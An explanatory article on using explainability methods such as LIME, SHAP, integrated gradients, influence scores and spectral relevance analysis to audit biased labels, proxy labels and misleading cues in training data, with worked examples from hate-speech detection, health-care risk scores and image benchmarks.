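# Using explainability methods to audit training data and labelling bias

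## How labels become biased and which explanation methods are used to check them

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that already have an answer, called a label, such as "abusive" for an online comment or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. The annotator who assigns the label is usually a person, but sometimes another model. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake, training pushes the model to repeat it.

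Developers usually test a model by holding back part of the data and measuring how often the model agrees with labels it has not seen. This test does not catch the annotators' prejudice, because they labelled the held-back data too, and a model that has picked up their prejudice scores better for it. An auditor who suspects the labels can ask people better placed to judge the data to relabel a sample, but this costs money and goes faster with some idea of where to look. Explainability methods, which are techniques for finding out what a model's outputs depend on, can suggest where to look by letting the auditor work backwards from the model to the labels that shaped it.

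### From instruction to model

Suppose a company wants to filter abusive comments and tells its annotators to label any comment containing a slur as abusive. Annotators who follow this instruction carefully will still label comments as abusive when people use a slur about themselves in friendly conversation with one another.

The annotators then bring their own habits to reading the data. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a framework covering thirty types of bias in AI systems, lists implicit biases, cultural perspectives and selective attention among these habits. For example, an annotator who does not speak a dialect may mistake a greeting in it for a threat.

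Many projects collect several judgements per comment and keep the majority's. This reduces errors that annotators make independently, but it can increase errors that most of them tend to make. If three annotators each get a comment wrong one time in five, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only about one time in ten. If each of them misreads a certain dialect six times in ten, the majority misreads it about 65% of the time. If the company stores only the majority's answer, it also loses the record of any disagreement.

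Next, whoever assembles the training set may drop the comments on which annotators disagreed. If those disagreements are concentrated in one group's speech, the set loses that group's hard cases. The company may then use a model trained on the remaining comments to pre-label the next batch. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that such semi-automated labels are especially likely to compound biases already in the data.

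Outsiders can rarely retrace these steps from documentation. California (since January 2026) and the European Union both require developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these summaries describe a dataset's contents vaguely and include very little about how or why people made it that way. An outside auditor usually has at most the inputs, the finished labels and a model.

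### Five kinds of error

Random label noise is error that does not depend on who or what the example is about, such as when a tired annotator labels a handwritten "9" as "4". As long as well under half of the labels are wrong for every kind of example, correct labels remain the majority, and a model with enough data can still learn the right rule.

Labelling bias is systematic error that depends on a group or on a feature of the example. Blum and Stangl's theoretical paper *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a résumé-scoring system trained on a biased hiring manager's past scores. In their model, the manager changes each positive label in the disadvantaged group to a negative one with a fixed probability and leaves all other labels alone. If 80% of the group's applicants with strong résumés are suitable and the manager marks down 40% of the suitable ones, only 48% of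 the strong résumés carry a positive label (0.8 × 0.6). Because this is below half, the rule that makes the fewest errors on these data rejects all of them, and more data from the same manager will not change that.

An annotation artifact is a pattern in the data that results from how annotators work and predicts the label, but is irrelevant to the task. When crowd workers are asked to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, many use words such as "nobody" or "never". A model can then predict "contradiction" from that one word, without using the other sentence, even if all the labels are correct.

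The labels may also all be correct when the bias lies in which examples reach the training set, and rechecking them will then reveal nothing wrong. Blum and Stangl suppose that some suitable applicants from the disadvantaged group are missing from the records, perhaps because they had other options. For example, suppose nine applicants from this group have strong résumés and six of them are suitable. If the data include only two of those six but all three unsuitable applicants, the model again learns to reject everyone in the group with a strong résumé.

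How much missing examples matter is open to dispute. Ceccon and colleagues took five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, and either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped their positive labels to negative. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing group members did less harm than the fairness literature generally assumes, while flipping labels did more, especially when input features revealed the group. However, they removed people regardless of label, so the result does not cover cases where the missing members are those who merit a positive label.

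Finally, a proxy label is an easily recorded quantity used in place of what the developer wants to predict. It can be a bad choice even when every value is accurate.

The meanings of "label bias" and "proxy" vary between papers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for health care, uses "label bias" only for a biased proxy label, while Ceccon and colleagues use "proxies" for input features that reveal a person's group.

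### A proxy label in American health care

US health systems buy software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

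The manufacturer had trained the model to predict medical costs, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues trace this gap to unequal access to care and to patients' dealings with the health system. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need.

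The researchers found this by comparing scores with outcomes such as diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, not by explaining the model. An explanation might well have reassured them, because race was not among the inputs and a patient's past bills and diagnoses are sensible predictors of future bills.

The study's best-known finding is that correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap at the margin closed. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to replacing the cost label with a closer measure of need, but the simulation changed which patients were selected, not the label. When Obermeyer and colleagues did train new models on different labels,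 switching from cost to chronic conditions was enough to nearly double the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

### Why fairness rules do not repair biased labels

Developers often respond to unequal treatment by adding a fairness rule that the model must meet while it fits the labels. Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, which is the share accepted among people whose correct answer is positive. Equalized odds requires both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which is the share accepted among people whose correct answer is negative.

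Equal opportunity and equalized odds thus depend on knowing the correct answers. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that an agent who means to be accurate but is biased has overwritten the true labels, which nobody observes. They define both rules on the true labels, but a developer has only the recorded labels and computes the rules on them.

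A small example similar to Blum and Stangl's model shows the consequence. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable, but a manager labels 10 of the suitable people in B as unsuitable. A perfect model accepts the 50 suitable people in each group. Measured against the recorded labels, its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Its false positive rate is zero in A but 10 out of 60, or 17%, in B, because the 10 mislabelled people count as false positives. The perfect model therefore fails equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for groups that differ in their real share of positives or in their label noise.

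Blum and Stangl's main result is that equal opportunity does better. The perfect model satisfies it in the example above, and they prove that training under this constraint can recover the best possible model from badly corrupted labels. If group B makes up at most a third of the population, and fewer than a quarter of true outcomes go against the best prediction, recovery works for any flipping rate below 100%. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the theorem to other data distributions and classes of model. However, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, cite Blum and Stangl only for the failures.

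The theorem has strong premises, though. The two groups must contain equal shares of suitable people, the data must be unlimited, and the flips must fall at random among B's positives. Prejudice is seldom random. Suppose the 10 people whom the manager marked down are all the ones who attended one college. A model that rejects those 10 and accepts the other 40 agrees with every recorded label. Against those labels, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds even though it reproduces the manager's prejudice.

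Demographic parity ignores labels and would flag the difference between 40 and 50. It is a fair test only if we already know that the groups are equally suitable, and biased selection can make even a perfect model fail it. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, half of B's suitable applicants are missing, so a perfect model accepts 25 of the remaining 75, a third, compared with half in A. Jiang and Nachum's remedy, which gives some training examples more weight than others, also assumes that the true labels would satisfy a particular fairness rule, and the labels in the data cannot confirm either assumption.

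In the college example, however, part of the input predicts the manager's errors, and a model trained on his labels will have learned that pattern. Explanation methods can reveal patterns like this.

### Four families of method

Feature attribution is for finding out which parts of an input moved the model's output, and by how much. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several such methods share one form:

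f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, φ₀ is a starting value, and each other φ is the contribution of one part of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image. For a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, "sneeze" and "headache" might have positive contributions and "no fatigue" a negative one.

The flu illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, with random words deleted or patches greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Each word's or patch's weight in the sum is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and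 "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One explanation picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with what the label is about.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals an input's features one at a time, records how far each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages these shifts over all possible orders. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input and adds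 up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, so that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at a neural network's output and passes the score back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units that fed each layer, until it reaches the input.

These methods can disagree even on a simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number because it sets the minimum. SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, splits the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations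 of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who reports scores should state those assumptions.

Pixels and words are often too small a unit for an auditor's question. Someone checking skin-cancer labels may want to know whether the model reacts to rulers, which doctors sometimes lay beside a mole. Concept-based explanation deals in properties of that size. Its standard tool is the concept activation vector. At any given layer, a neural network represents an image as a long list of numbers, its activations. The auditor collects some images with rulers and some without, trains a simple linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the direction that leads from "without" to "with". Calling that direction v, the activations of a new image a, and the model's "malignant" score computed from them h(a), the test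 is the slope of the score along v:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

A positive value means that a small step towards "ruler" raises the score for "malignant". The share of malignant images with a positive value summarises the model's reliance on the concept. The auditor has to think of testing for rulers before the method can reveal this reliance.

Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the training examples that pushed the model towards it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but it takes far too much computation for large datasets. Researchers instead estimate the effect with an influence score, which is the estimated change in the loss on one example when another gets more weight. In a demonstration by Jørgensen and colleagues, a model mistook a handwritten "4" for a "2", and the training images with the most harmful influence were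 "2"s of similar shape. The researchers had planted no errors in that dataset. A high score can therefore point to either a wrong label or a correctly labelled example that looks similar to the misclassified one.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a few active features, many of which people can name after looking at examples. It is useful when an auditor does not know in advance which concept to test.

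### The order of work

An audit starts with a question specific enough to test, such as "Did annotators mark comments in this dialect as abusive more often than equally hostile comments in standard English?" This question names the group, the label and the comparison, whereas "Are the labels biased?" is too vague. Obermeyer and colleagues had a specific question and the outcome data to answer it, so they did not need to search for bias.

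Without such data, the auditor uses one or more of the four families of methods to list suspicious cues or examples. An empty list could mean only that the method missed the bias, so the auditor then tests the method by planting a known bias in a copy of the data and checking whether the method finds it.

Anything the search finds is only a suspected bias, because a model may rely on a slur for the good reason that comments containing it are mostly abusive. To confirm a bias, the auditor needs evidence from outside the recorded labels, usually a small "trusted set" that better-placed people have labelled more carefully. The right correction then depends on the kind of error. Relabelling the dialect comments would help if the annotator was biased, but relabelling would not have helped the hospital, because its cost figures were already correct.

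## What a model's explanation can show about why labels were assigned

An auditor who uses an explanation of a model to learn about its training labels draws three conclusions in sequence. Suppose an explanation of an abuse filter highlights words from one dialect. The auditor first concludes that the model relies on these words, then that annotators labelled posts containing them "abusive" more often than otherwise similar posts without them, and finally that the words influenced the annotators' decisions. Each conclusion can be false even if the previous one is true, so each must be checked separately.

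### Does the model rely on the cue?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it matches the reasons a person would give. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares hate-speech classifiers on both. One test of faithfulness removes the words the explanation highlights and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Another keeps only those words and measures the drop from the original confidence. Suppose a model gives "abusive" a probability of 0.90 for a post, 0.35 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. The first drop is 0.55 and the second is 0.05, so the prediction depends mostly on the highlighted words.

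How plausible an explanation looks is a poor guide to how faithfully it reflects what the model relied on. Of the ten model configurations Muscato and colleagues report for English posts, the one with the largest drop after deletion (0.479) had one of the lowest scores for overlap with the words people had highlighted (0.141). Another scored 0.539 on overlap but had a smaller drop (0.417). An auditor who already suspects prejudice will find a highlighted dialect word convincing, but should still delete or replace the word and run the model again.

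### Do the labels follow the cue?

A model can rely on a cue that the labels do not follow. Suppose speakers of dialect A swear more than speakers of dialect B in friendly conversation. The annotators know this and label the same share of posts abusive in both dialects. To predict their labels, a good model has to correct for the difference:

hostility = swearing − usual swearing in the dialect

The model needs the dialect to make this correction, and being in dialect A lowers a post's score. An auditor could mistake this for leniency towards speakers of A, although the annotators flagged both dialects equally often.

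Statisticians call dialect a suppressor variable here. It is not associated with the label, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading. They cite proofs that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can give such a variable a non-zero score. They conclude that a high score on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, does not necessarily mean that the model uses it to predict the answer.

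The auditor can check this without a model by counting how often annotators flagged posts in each dialect. It helps to compare the rates both across all posts and among posts with the same amount of swearing. In the example, the overall rates are the same, but among posts with equal swearing, annotators flagged those in A less often, as expected if swearing means less in that dialect.

The cue may also come from earlier training. Developers commonly take a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on their own labels. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, pretrained an image classifier on photos in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on photos of dogs and cats with no people in them. The model was still highly sensitive to people, a cue it could not have learned from the second set of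 labels.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matched sentence that reversed the stereotype. Across more than 780 saved stages of training, the preference appeared early and then stayed largely stable. In one model, most of the rise came within the first 7% of pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on the other's data as well as its own, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

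A model can keep its original bias when it is adapted to a task without fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) adapted models by prompt alone, with no task labels that could have introduced bias. The adapted models' gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias of the original model.

Other studies find a larger role for the fine-tuning data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), whose experiments include predicting people's occupations from online biographies, attributes most of the variation in the final models' bias to the fine-tuning dataset. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that image models inherit bias from pretraining but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it. The results may differ partly because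 of how directly the fine-tuning data address the cue and how much of the model the developer retrains. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to the pretraining images as a false cue, then distributed it evenly across the classes of the fine-tuning data. The bias persisted when they retrained only the last layer but disappeared when they retrained every layer.

An auditor therefore cannot assume either source, but can use a control from the same study. Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow circle, which their pretrained model associated with tennis balls, onto images from a dataset that has no tennis-ball class. The circle affected the answers of models that had started from pretraining, but not those of models trained from scratch on the smaller dataset. For an abuse filter, the equivalent is to train a simple word-based model from scratch on the same labels. If that model doesn't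 use the cue, pretraining probably supplied it, unless the simple model is too weak to learn it. Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps, because results can vary between runs. In ten otherwise identical runs that Yahia and colleagues compared, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points, although the overall score varied by only 4.

### Did the cue move the annotators?

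Labels can correlate with a cue that annotators never responded to, if the cue tends to accompany something they did respond to. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) searches for features that predict which of two chatbot responses an annotator prefers, and warns that these features correlate with the choices but may not have caused them. A model can still learn the features even if they did not influence the annotators.

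A hypothetical dataset that could have arisen in two ways shows how serious the problem is. Annotators have labelled 400 of 1,000 posts in dialect A as abusive, and 200 of 1,000 posts in dialect B.

In world 1, 200 posts in each dialect really are abusive. The annotators caught all of them but also flagged 200 of A's 800 harmless posts. In world 2, 400 of the A posts and 200 of the B posts really are abusive, and the annotators made no mistakes.

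The auditor fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with dialect as the input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · A

Here p is the probability of the label "abusive", and A is 1 for a post in dialect A and 0 for a post in dialect B. The coefficient for dialect is the difference between the two groups' log odds:

β₁ = ln(0.4 / 0.6) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.98

So the odds of the label are about 2.7 times as high in A as in B. The calculation uses only recorded labels, so the result is the same in both worlds.

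Adding the text of the posts as an input helps only if wrongly flagged posts differ from abusive ones in a way the model can detect. If the flagged posts look the same whether they were wrongly flagged or abusive, the training set is identical in both cases. The same training procedure then produces the same model, so no explanation method can show which case is true.

A trusted relabelling supplies it.

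| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A posts with the label "abusive" | 400 | 400 |
| A posts that really are abusive | 200 | 400 |
| Coefficient for dialect | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A's "abusive" labels that survive relabelling | 200 | 400 |
| B's "abusive" labels that survive relabelling | 200 | 200 |

Even a small sample would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. If someone who knows dialect A well relabels 20 of its flagged posts without error, they should confirm about 10 of the labels in world 1 and all 20 in world 2. The chance of confirming all 20 in world 1 is below one in a million. Real relabellers make mistakes and may share the original annotators' prejudices, so an actual audit needs a larger sample and carefully chosen relabellers.

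Real posts are also rarely as similar as the example requires. Suppose most of the 200 wrongly flagged posts contain a friendly greeting that only speakers of A use. The model will give the greeting a high score, and an auditor who speaks the dialect will see the mistake at once. The explanation saves this auditor a lot of reading, but the auditor still has to know what the greeting means to tell world 1 from world 2. An auditor who does not speak the dialect might take it for a threat, as the annotators did.

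### Biased labels that leave no trace in the explanation

An explanation that highlights nothing suspicious does not show that the labels are unbiased either. In a variant of the example, the annotators see each author's profile photo beside the post. Two groups of authors write the same kinds of posts, and 20% of each group's posts are abusive, but the annotators flag 40% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's. The developer trains the model on the text alone.

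The text does not reveal the group, so the model learns an average rate of about 30% for both. Feature attribution cannot point to the photo, because the photo is not an input. The annotators' prejudice against A has made the model stricter with everyone, including B. Comparing the share flagged in each group would expose the bias, if someone had recorded each author's group.

A model may also fail to learn a bias, or learn it only weakly, because the affected group is rare in the data. In *Exposing Racial Dialect Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Marchiori Manerba and Morini tested explanation methods on a collection of about 73,000 tweets in which earlier studies had documented bias against African-American English. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect abuse and averaged each word's integrated-gradients score over the test set. The highest-scoring words for "abusive"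 were mostly insults and swear words, and dialect terms did not stand out.

The researchers then used a dialect classifier to look for test tweets in African-American English. They found only 74 among roughly 15,000, even after lowering the classifier's recommended threshold. Annotators had labelled 65 of the 74 (88%) abusive, compared with 32% of the whole collection. This gap could reflect bias against the dialect, but it doesn't prove it, since the classifier may have favoured tweets full of swearing. The SHAP explanations gave no hint of this possible bias, because they ranked ordinary swear words highest on these tweets too.

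Marchiori Manerba and Morini conclude that explanation methods alone could not effectively reveal the bias, though their results contain a hint of it. The model misclassified three of the nine harmless dialect tweets as abusive, and in these cases both methods highlighted words that the writers had used neutrally. Nine tweets are too few to show whether the model had absorbed the annotators' bias.

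### Annotators' own reasons

If the model's explanation cannot show why annotators chose a label, the auditor might ask them. A few datasets include rationales, which are words that annotators highlighted, or sentences they wrote, to justify a label. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers classify each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, they asked workers to highlight the words that could justify this label. *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes such data as still scarce for hate speech and adds word-level rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English.

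Annotators' rationales give the auditor a second list of cues to compare with the model's. If annotators highlighted a word that the model also relies on, the model is less likely to have picked up that cue from pretraining. If the model relies on a word that nobody highlighted, the word may be a shortcut, or it may have influenced the annotators without their reporting it.

How a project collects its rationales limits what they can show. The workers on HateXplain highlighted nothing in posts that the majority considered normal, so there is no record of which words they noticed and judged harmless. An auditor checking how annotators treated a dialect would want that record. Mathew and colleagues also tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting but could not always reach them, so some rationales come from people justifying a label that someone else chose.

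In the other well-known dataset, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), workers explained labels they had been given. They saw existing pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote why the label was right. They also highlighted words, under rules that differed by label. In "neutral" pairs, for instance, they could highlight words only in the second sentence, so an auditor who found that neutral labels depend on the second sentence might simply have rediscovered this rule. Some of the explanations were also wrong. In a sample of 1,000, Camburu and colleagues counted about 10% as wrong overall and nearly 20% for entailment.

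These explanations can still help detect annotation artifacts. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict the label from the second sentence alone and another to write the explanation from that same sentence. The first got 66 of 100 test labels right, but the second produced only about 7 correct explanations. A model that often predicts the right label but rarely explains it correctly is probably exploiting an artifact. However, the explanations do not reveal how the artifact arose, because the workers who explained why a sentence containing "nobody" was a contradiction were justifying a sentence someone else had written.

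Even an annotator who explains her own label immediately may be wrong about its cause. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

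Another of their experiments is closer to an audit for dialect bias. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent was the same in both versions, yet most students who saw the warm version found it attractive and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. The students who disliked him said his accent had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their opinion of him had lowered their rating of his accent. An annotator who has already decided that a post is hostile might likewise cite a dialect word that did not affect the decision.

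Nisbett and Wilson propose that people often explain their judgments by inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the actual one. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If so, an annotator who highlights a slur is probably naming a real reason. But an annotator swayed by the post's dialect will rarely say so, because few people consider dialect a good reason to call a post abusive.

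Researchers dispute how far this pessimism should go. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had influenced their choices. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted a participant's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers did, even though the observers had seen all of those choices.

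The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the newer studies weighed attributes that the researchers had listed for them, but no labelling task lists dialect as an attribute. An annotator may therefore report accurately how much a slur affected their label without knowing that the spelling around it also affected it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, objects that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Introspection may still be reliable about the process, but an auditor needs to know the causes.

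Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing people's choices rather than by asking people about them. An auditor can test labels the same way, by writing a post in both dialects with the same meaning and showing each annotator one version at random. If annotators flag one version more often, the dialect influenced them, whatever reasons they give.

### When disagreement is not error

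These checks are simplest when each post has one correct label. Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as reading a greeting as a threat. At other times they agree on what a post means but disagree about whether it belongs on the platform, as with a slur between friends. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can check whether an annotator would change the label after learning a missing fact or rereading the instructions. If not, the disagreement reflects different views, and relabelling will only replace one view with another.

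Existing audits do not always distinguish the two. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these cases and found a problem in 335 of them. Some look like errors, such as posts labelled "normal" that contain derogatory language about a group. Others involve an inconsistent boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech", where two researchers' opinion does not obviously count for more than three annotators'. The review also left out posts on which the model agreed with the label, which is where a bias the model had learned would appear.

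Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. Muscato and colleagues report agreement on HateXplain of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For a Portuguese dataset labelled by two experts, the figures are 0.75 and 0.62, so the experts agreed more about which comments were offensive than about which words made them offensive. Keeping only the words that a majority highlighted discards this variation.

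Mathew and colleagues also excluded from their analysis 919 posts that the three annotators had each labelled differently. These made up 6.0% of the posts from Gab, a social network, but only 2.7% of those from Twitter, so excluding them changed the balance between the two sources. A model can learn from annotators' disagreement without losing much accuracy. When Muscato and colleagues trained one type of model on the annotators' shares of votes and rationales instead of the majority's choices, its accuracy on majority labels fell only from 69.6% to 68.7%, and its predictions came closer to the actual spread of opinion.

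Vote shares do not show which annotators disagreed, and an auditor often needs to know. Suppose each of the 1,000 posts in dialect A went to one of three annotators at random, and the annotators labelled 400 as abusive. All three may have flagged 40% of their posts, or one may have flagged 80% and the other two 20% each. Differences between the posts cannot explain the second pattern, because each annotator received a random third of them, so the label must depend partly on who read the post. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only if the file records who labelled each post.

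The auditor cannot tell from the gap alone who is right. The strict annotator may be misreading the dialect, or may recognise insults that the other two miss. If all three annotators are at 40%, they might still share the same prejudice, and the auditor needs a trusted set from people outside the group to detect it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions push many annotators' judgments in the same direction, so that averaging does not cancel the effect. They have not yet tested this. They also point out that datasets of preferences between chatbot responses do not reliably include annotator identifiers. Without identifiers, an auditor cannot tell whether a suspicious pattern comes from one person's habits or from everyone's. Where identifiers exist, they can be informative. Movva and colleagues predicted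 unseen choices better after estimating separate weights for each annotator, using only a few examples from each.

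## Finding misleading cues in image datasets

An auditor of text can often guess which cues to check, such as dialect or swearing. Photographs and X-rays also contain cues that nobody has thought of, such as a watermark in one corner, and a model can learn any of them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

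Most well-documented misleading cues come from collection bias, not labelling bias. Suppose dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, and these moles are more often cancerous. The ruler will then predict "malignant" even if every label is correct. If annotators instead called harmless moles malignant because they saw a ruler, the labels would be wrong. A model trained on either dataset may rely on rulers, so after finding the cue, the auditor has to check the labels of the images that contain it.

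### Searching a whole class of images

An attribution map shows the pixel scores for a single image, so an auditor who wants to search a dataset has to compare many maps:

1. Train a model on the labels and compute an attribution map for every image of one class, or for a large sample.
2. Group the maps by similarity.
3. Look at the images in the odd groups and ask what they share apart from the class.
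4. Name the suspected cue, then test it by removing it from some images and adding it to others.
5. Find every image that contains the cue and count how often it appears with each label.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm for the grouping, which they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks each one to a small grid, 20 by 20 in their experiments. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. The links go into a matrix W, which has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The algorithm subtracts one from the other:

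L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that summarise the matrix, show how many groups the links form. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group that has no links to the rest. Suppose there are four maps, with map 1 linked to map 2 and map 3 linked to map 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are seldom so cleanly separated. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second one, called the "eigengap", still indicates two groups. An auditor can use the eigengap to decide how many groups to inspect and, by comparing it across classes, which classes to look at first.

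Grouping the photographs themselves is simpler than grouping their explanation maps, but it can miss small cues. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped pictures of horses this way, the groups reflected scene and colour. A watermark covers too few pixels to affect such a grouping, but it stands out in an explanation map if the model relies on it.

### Watermarks on horses

The horse pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that researchers had used for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in fixed regions of the picture. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The two models recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the classifier and 81.60% for the network.

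The maps showed that the network relied mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often relied on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had a source tag at the bottom, a line of text naming the website they came from. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps. In one, the evidence was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures, presumably because the tag falls on a different part of the grid in each format.

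Editing the pictures confirmed the finding. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label it "horse". The tagged pictures did show horses, so this was collection bias, which relabelling would not have removed.

An auditor who had explained only the neural network's predictions would have missed the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's pretraining, from which it had already learned what horses look like, and partly to the classifier's use of fixed regions. The comparison does not isolate either cause, because they fine-tuned the network on the 2012 edition of the benchmark and trained the classifier on the 2007 edition. Still, the comparison is a good reason to audit a dataset with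 more than one kind of model.

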